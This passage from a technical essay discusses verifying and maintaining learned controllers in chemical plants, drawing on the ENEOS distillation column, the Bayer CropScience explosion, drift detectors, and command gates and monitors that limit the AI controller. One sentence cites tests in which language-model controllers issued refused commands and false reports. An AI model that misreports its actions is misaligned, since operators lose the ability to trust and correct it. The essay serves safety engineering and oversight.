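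An owner can also make a smaller claim. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new type of aircraft. Flight tests cannot show that the whole fleet will operate safely for its lifetime, but they may support confidence in the first six months with a few aircraft. Experience from those six months then supports a claim about the next six with a larger fleet. The same reasoning applies to a controller with limited authority on the column. After a month without problems, the owner needs only enough confidence for the next month, with a trip as backup that does not depend on how good the controller is.

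### Prior use in the standards

The process industry already relies on operating experience when it chooses safety devices. Under IEC 61511, an owner can justify a device by prior use, with evidence about the manufacturer's quality and configuration management, the device's exact identity, its performance in similar conditions, and the amount of operating experience with it. A pressure transmitter can often be justified this way, because thousands of identical units do the same simple job in many plants.

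A controller trained for one column usually can't be credited with operating experience from other plants. Its supplier may have used the same learning algorithm at 50 plants, but each plant has its own trained model, so the record is mainly evidence about the training method. That may be a good reason to choose the supplier, but it doesn't establish a failure rate for the model on this column.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4, although part 7 contains a warning that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Under the 3/*T* rule, functions that act continuously would need at least 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 2 and at least 300 million for SIL 4.

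### ENEOS Materials, 2020 to 2026

A reinforcement-learning controller has run part of a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan since 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, supplied the controller. All the figures below come from Yokogawa, ENEOS Materials, or an article that Yokogawa supported.

Before the project, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional loops and model-based controllers had not achieved this, partly because rain and snow upset the column. Yokogawa built a controller that sets the valves directly, using FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), a learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

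The companies went through most of the stages described above. Yokogawa (2022) reports that engineers trained the controller on a simulator built from the plant's design data, then checked it against past operating records, including periods with problems, and against live readings. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* says that for the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and entered by hand the ones they accepted. The controller took direct control on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or any off-specification product.

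Even after the six months of review, some of the AI's moves surprised the operators. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. Operators who enter each move themselves can leave out the surprising ones, so those moves may not get a real test until the AI has direct control.

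ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of further operation in which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40% less steam and carbon dioxide than under manual control. This figure is based only on the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not on the whole plant's steam use.

The protections are conventional. Fixed rules limit what the controller can do, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and safety systems stay active. Operators can switch the controller off and return to normal control, and the companies planned how to respond if it malfunctioned. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said in 2026 that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". He also said the model had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without model-related problems.

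If no dangerous failure occurred in the 35-day test, the 3/*T* rule gives an upper limit of 3.6 × 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 12 days. Four years without one would give a limit of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 0.75 a year, which is still more than eight times the IEC 61511 figure for ordinary control. The true rate may be far lower. No test of finite length can show that the model's reliability is 100%, the figure that staff at the plant gave Yokogawa.

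The four years may also cover more than one version of the model. Yokogawa's case story describes a new version that began operating in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown, but its 2023 press release states that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant. If the case story is right, the 35 days do not count towards the new version's operating experience. Plant staff later worked on refining the model further, so the version now in service may have run for less than four years.

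"Model-related problems" is also a vague category. If a fixed rule blocked a bad valve movement, the staff might reasonably have recorded that the system worked as intended. Yokogawa's figures do not include how often the limits or interlocks acted, so they cover the controller and its protection together. The case is strong evidence that a learned controller can save steam for years on a difficult column, but much weaker evidence that the controller rarely issues dangerous commands.

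### Newer installations and the incident record

Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated FKDPP controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they run the unit that removes acid gases. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a three-phase introduction, again with simulator training and the existing safety functions in place. The reported savings are 10% to 15% of steam and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% of electricity (Cook, 2025). More plants may follow, because Yokogawa's main control system now supports AI control. The release with this support, CENTUM R7.02, has been on sale since 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

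Little has been published about how learned controllers fail in process plants. The accidents at Buncefield and Taum Sauk involved conventional controls, and the Uber accident happened on a public road. Joo and Kim's dry-air tests are a useful exception, because the published results include the language models' refused commands and false reports as well as their successes.

A lack of accident reports would be very weak evidence about the controllers, because the protection around them usually works. With 0.5 demands on the trip a year and protection that only just meets the target of one rupture in 50,000 years, the example column will have about 25,000 demands for every rupture. Accident boards investigate events that cause serious harm, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies largely on press coverage, so neither would normally record a column that tripped safely.

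Unpublished near misses weaken the statistics. If only a fraction *r* of dangerous failures becomes public, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*T* to 3/(*rT*). Suppose similar controllers have run for 20 plant-years in total with no published failure. With complete reporting, the limit is 0.15 a year. If one failure in ten becomes public, it is 1.5 a year, and the true value of *r* is unknown. The lack of published failures still makes frequent, serious accidents unlikely, since these are hard to hide. To learn more, other owners would need the number of trips, monitor takeovers and blocked commands at each plant, along with the hours of operation and the controller version in use.

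## Keeping the verification valid after start-up

An owner who records trips, takeovers and controller versions can also use those records to check whether the column still matches the one engineers verified. Each proof, calculation and test applies to one program and one plant at one date. Afterwards, condensers foul, suppliers update models, and people work around whatever slows them down. Process plants already have procedures for handling these changes, and most can be adapted to a learned controller.

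### What counts as a change

US process safety law requires written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. *Management of Change* (2004), part of a US Department of Energy handbook, reprints the clause. Before any change, the employer must settle its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the new operating instructions and how long the change will last. The version in the Washington Administrative Code's *Management of change* includes the fifth item, who may authorise the change. A stricter rule in the same code also requires the employer to document any new or worsened hazard, and covers temporary repairs.

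The law exempts a "replacement in kind", which US regulators define as one that satisfies the design specifications, according to SAFTENG's *Replacement in Kind… is it really?*. A new valve with the same materials and ratings has usually qualified, though SAFTENG questions this practice. An identical copy of a network restored from a backup can qualify, but a retrained network cannot, because no specification states what it should do in every condition.

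For a language model, the controller includes the prompt, the sampling settings and the hosting provider as well as the weights. A provider can change how the model runs without changing its name, as Rosenthal's trouble with the reasoning setting showed. The column can also change while the controller stays the same:

| Change | Evidence lost | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Proofs about the network, simulation results, failure-free hours | The proofs, simulation, running beside the existing controller, limited authority |
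| A new sentence in the prompt, or a new sampling setting | Simulation results, failure-free hours | Replay of recorded situations, simulation of rare events, limited authority |
| Same model, new hosting provider | Response times, confirmed settings, failure-free hours | A check of the settings, replay, time-outs and dropped connections |
| Recalibrated pressure transmitter on the controller's input | The match between live readings and training data | Known pressures followed from the transmitter to the controller's input, then replay with corrected readings |
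| Lighter solvent in the feed | Demand rate, trip response time, relief valve size, monitor threshold, and everything tested on the old simulator | The hazard study and almost every later step |

The proof that a high pressure signal shuts off the steam remains valid after all five changes. The change to a lighter feed invalidates the most evidence, yet the team that maintains the controller might never hear about it. A change form for feedstock should therefore include a question about whether a learned controller runs on the unit.

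CISA advises owners to update AI models continuously with new plant data. That advice conflicts with keeping the evidence valid, since every update restarts the count of failure-free hours. Unless an update corrects a dangerous fault, it makes more sense to install several together, perhaps at a planned shutdown.

OSHA (2006), the US workplace safety agency, explains that employers planning a change need to know the original design intent, especially where staff turnover is high. For the column, that means keeping the training data, the simulator version and the reason for each setpoint limit. For every setpoint, the log should identify the model file (by checksum), prompt, settings and provider used. It should also record the readings the controller received, the setpoint it proposed, the gate's decision and the value read back from the plant. CISA recommends giving the AI its own identity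 in the log, so that investigators can tell its actions from an operator's.

### Proof tests

A proof test checks for failures that would otherwise stay hidden until someone needed the trip. On the column, technicians apply a pressure above 7 bar to the trip's transmitters, time the closing of the shutoff valves and return everything to service. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* also includes a comparison with earlier test results. A valve that closed in three seconds last year and takes six now is getting worse, even though it still passes a ten-second limit.

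The usual formula for the trip's failure probability assumes that each test finds every hidden failure. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reports that tests sometimes don't. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons, for example that technicians cannot test some parts while the process is running, or without destroying them. Suppose the yearly test finds a fraction *c* of dangerous failures, and the rest remain until an overhaul after *L* years. Then

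*P* ≈ *c* · λ*T*/2 + (1 − *c*) · λ*L*/2

If the test of the column's single trip chain finds 90% of failures (*c*) and the chain is overhauled every ten years, the probability of failure on demand (*P*) is 1.7%, compared with 0.88% for a perfect test. The 10% of failures that the test misses nearly double *P* and lower the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

Repeating a test on an unchanged network should produce the same outputs, apart from rounding, so a larger difference can reveal a change that nobody recorded. Engineers can replay a fixed set of past situations, including hot afternoons, every month. If the controller is a language model with random sampling, they need to repeat each situation many times and compare the results statistically.

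The parts around the controller rarely act and can fail unnoticed, so they need ordinary proof tests. Technicians can send the command gate a forbidden setpoint, give the runtime monitor an artificial reading of 6.8 bar, and unplug the controller to see whether the fallback takes over. In each test they should check the steam valve itself, because a message on a screen does not show that the valve moved.

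### Bypasses

Technicians sometimes have to bypass a trip, for instance to calibrate a transmitter while the column runs. A bypass permit normally records who asked for it, why, what protects the plant in the meantime and when it expires.

The time limit follows from how often the trip is allowed to fail. At 0.5 demands a year, the column's trip may fail on at most 0.4% of demands. If demands arrive at random, bypassing the whole trip for 0.4% of a year, or 35 hours, leaves no allowance for component failures. The owner can reduce the risk by switching off the learned controller during the bypass and holding the column at conservative setpoints.

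The protections around a learned controller can also lose their effect without anyone touching a bypass switch, for example when someone raises the monitor's threshold from 6.7 to 6.9 bar or adds a setpoint to the gate's permitted list. These edits take seconds and look like tuning. Temporary edits should need the same permit as a bypass, and permanent ones should need a full change review.

### Bayer CropScience, 2008

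A pesticide unit at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, exploded during its first restart with a new control system. No learned controller was involved. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) traces the accident to bypassed interlocks and an inadequate start-up review, among other causes.

The vessel that exploded was used to break down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent, a reaction that gives off heat. Operators were supposed to put clean solvent in the vessel and heat it to 135°C before adding any waste, so that the methomyl would break down as fast as it arrived. One interlock kept the feed valve closed below the minimum temperature, and another kept it closed until the liquid was circulating.

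Several operators said the heater could reach only about 130°C. Some of them had become used to bypassing the temperature interlock and opening the feed valve a few degrees early, after which the reaction supplied the missing heat. Bypassing it required a password they did not have, but supervisors commonly left their sessions open. The company's 2005 hazard study had assumed the interlock was always active.

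US rules require a safety review before a modified plant starts up, as OSHA (1996) explains. Bayer's review recorded equipment checks as complete when one valve was missing and another was broken. These faults upset the solvent mixture, so methomyl that should have crystallized stayed dissolved and ended up in the waste. The review also recorded the operating procedure as adequate, although operators were working from an unapproved draft that did not cover the new control system. Nobody did the required trial run of the vessel with solvent alone.

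At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty, unheated vessel with the temperature interlock bypassed. Programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed as well. Laboratory samples from an earlier stage contained up to eight times the permitted methomyl, but the staff did not review the results. That evening the temperature began to climb. The heat came from the reaction, because a closed valve was blocking the steam, but the operator believed the heater was working. The vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m. Two workers died, and authorities told more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

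The operator misread the rising temperature because it resembled a normal start-up, and a controller trained on normal start-ups might have made the same error. The interlock would have worked without any interpretation, since it only compared a temperature with a limit. The plant's records also included start-ups in which operators opened the feed valve early, and a network trained to imitate those operators could have learned to do the same. Before training on operating records, engineers should find and mark every period in which a bypass was active.

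CSB notes that the US version of IEC 61511 requires keys or passwords on bypass switches. The plant had the passwords, but the open sessions made them useless. The board also recommended that Bayer's hazard studies examine intentional bypassing, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017). For the column, such a study would cover the case where an operator defeats the monitor because it keeps interrupting production.

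### Detecting drift

Conditions can change even when nobody modifies the plant. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes feature drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the same inputs lead to a different outcome. Cooling water warmer than any in the training data is an example of feature drift. A fouled condenser causes concept drift, because the same steam flow and water temperature produce a higher pressure than before.

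Comparing today's readings with the training data can reveal warm water but may miss the fouling. *Maximizing information from chemical engineering data sets* (2022) notes that drifting processes often produce gradual shifts rather than statistical outliers. A better test for fouling is to predict the pressure from the steam flow and water temperature and check whether the error grows from week to week.

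Any detector sensitive enough to be useful also raises false alarms. Blakely (2026) calculates in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* that a detector checking the plant every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% means about three.

Blakely tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, adding artificial disturbances to normal records. One disturbance was a slowly drifting sensor with occasional dropouts. The table shows the share of affected readings that the best detector of each type flagged, at a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%.

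| Type of detector | Simulated process | Real plant |
|---|---|---|
| Classical statistics | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network | 100% | 10% |
| Dependencies between sensors | 100% | 2% |
| Cause-and-effect models | 100% | 17% |

An owner who had compared the detectors only on the simulator would have found no reason to prefer one. The low figures are less bad than they look, because real drift can last for days. A detector that checks every reading and flags 10% of them during drift would raise nearly 290 alarms a day, compared with three false ones. The test was also limited because the two processes were different and the test period overlapped the training data, which may have favoured some detectors.

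One of the classical detectors used only the rate of change of readings. On the real plant, it did no better than chance when Blakely shifted readings by a constant amount, as a miscalibrated transmitter also does. An owner should therefore use at least one detector that checks the values of the readings themselves.

The number of readings in each comparison also matters. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran common detectors on census data for 30 simulated days without any drift. With 50 records a day, the population stability index, a measure popular in banking, raised false alarms on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it raised them on an average of 1.6 days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions directly, gave false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 at either size. A third method, maximum mean discrepancy, gave just as few false alarms but detected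 almost none of the drift that Singh later added.

The column's controller makes 288 decisions a day, or 12 an hour, so any of these methods would have enough records for a daily comparison but not for an hourly one. Even 288 may be too few, because successive readings from a column are far more alike than successive records in a census.

Drift does not always require retraining. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes intervening only when drift coincides with measurably worse predictions, which avoids needless updates. That rule is sensible for retraining, but the owner of a hazardous plant should not wait for worse performance before narrowing the controller's permitted setpoint range, because narrowing it takes effect at once and sacrifices only a little steam.

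### When the monitor keeps blocking a useful controller

Suppose the learned controller saves a lot of steam but the gate blocks it many times a shift. At the block rate in Rosenthal's larger test, the column's operator would see about 92 blocks a day. After a few weeks, the operator would probably stop reading them or look for a way to turn the gate off.

The operators at Institute were in a similar position during the same start-up. High-level alarms kept stopping the centrifuges, the machines that separate crystals from liquid. Operators blamed an electrical fault in the new control system, bypassed the high-level trip and ran the centrifuges by hand. The fault did exist, but the levels were also high because the methomyl had not crystallised, and that methomyl later exploded. CSB recounts that after a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, 15 years earlier, investigators had recommended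 stricter handling of nuisance alarms and temporary interlock bypasses.

If the gate blocks the controller too often, the operator should switch off the controller and leave the gate on. The owner can make that the easy choice by letting any operator switch off the controller at any time, without a permit or an explanation, while requiring an engineer's approval to weaken the gate. Production pressure discourages this choice. Stocks of methomyl were running low before the 2008 restart, and a manager who has promised a steam saving will want the controller back on.

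Engineers then have to find out whether the controller or the limit is wrong. At Institute, the heater could not reach the temperature limit, so the company needed to either repair the heater or work out whether a lower limit was safe. The routine bypass let production continue without that decision. Most of the blocks in Rosenthal's test likewise came from a limit set exactly at the operator's target. A fixed rule helps. For instance, ten blocks for the same reason in a week could trigger a review, with the controller off until the review is finished.

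Routine blocks belong in a log and a weekly count, not among the alarms that operators must answer. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* calls alarms that an owner counts as protection "highly managed alarms", which need more administration and documentation than others. These alarms would be easier to miss if drift warnings were mixed in with them.

A controller that works well creates the opposite problem, because operators get little practice working without it. CISA warns of this loss of skill but gives no data on how quickly it happens. The 2008 accident is only indirect evidence, since those operators had an unfamiliar control system rather than too much automation. One told investigators that they were "pretty much guessing" at solvent amounts because the new system displayed them in different units. The column's owner could have each crew run one shift a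 month with the learned controller off and compare the pressure and product quality with earlier such shifts.

### What an assessor should look for

A functional safety audit checks whether people follow the procedures that the safety argument depends on. It achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. Bayer's 2005 corporate audit of the methomyl unit produced 17 findings, some about failures to track corrective actions. A self-assessment in 2007 showed that those problems were still unresolved. When the vessel exploded, some corrective actions were more than nine months overdue, including a revision of the unit's operating procedures. An assessor should therefore read the previous audit first and ask for proof that each corrective action is complete.

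**Trip counts** can show whether the assumed demand rate was right. If the column's true rate is 0.5 demands a year, the chance of two or more in one year is 9%, and the chance of three or more is 1.4%. Three trips in a year would therefore be good evidence that the assumed rate is too low, though two could be chance. The assessor has to separate real demands from false trips, and check whether the pressure reached 7 bar each time. A higher demand rate matters more for the single chain, which meets its target only up to about one demand every four years, than for the doubled trip on the column, which can tolerate frequent demands. Monitor takeovers happen more often than trips, so a rising trend appears there sooner.

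**Bypasses** should each have an expiry date that has not passed. The assessor can compare the permits with the safety PLC's record of active bypasses, and look for monitor thresholds and gate limits that differ from the approved values. Repeated short bypasses of one interlock matter as much as a long one, because they suggest that the plant cannot run as designed.

**Model versions** are easy to check when the model runs on the plant's own computers, because the checksum of the running file should match the last approved change. With a hosted model, the owner cannot see the file, so the assessor has to rely on the provider's version record and the monthly replays. Undocumented changes also occur in conventional systems. Investigators at Institute found that an undocumented change in the new control program had closed the heating and cooling valves together and stopped the circulation 12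 minutes before the explosion, but the CSB concluded that the cooler could not have prevented the accident even with full flow.

Operators should be able to run the column without the learned controller. The assessor can choose an ordinary shift, ask the crew to switch the controller off, and check whether they can hold the column steady with the conventional loops. If they cannot, the plant has lost its manual fallback, and the owner should restrict the controller's authority until the crew has retrained.
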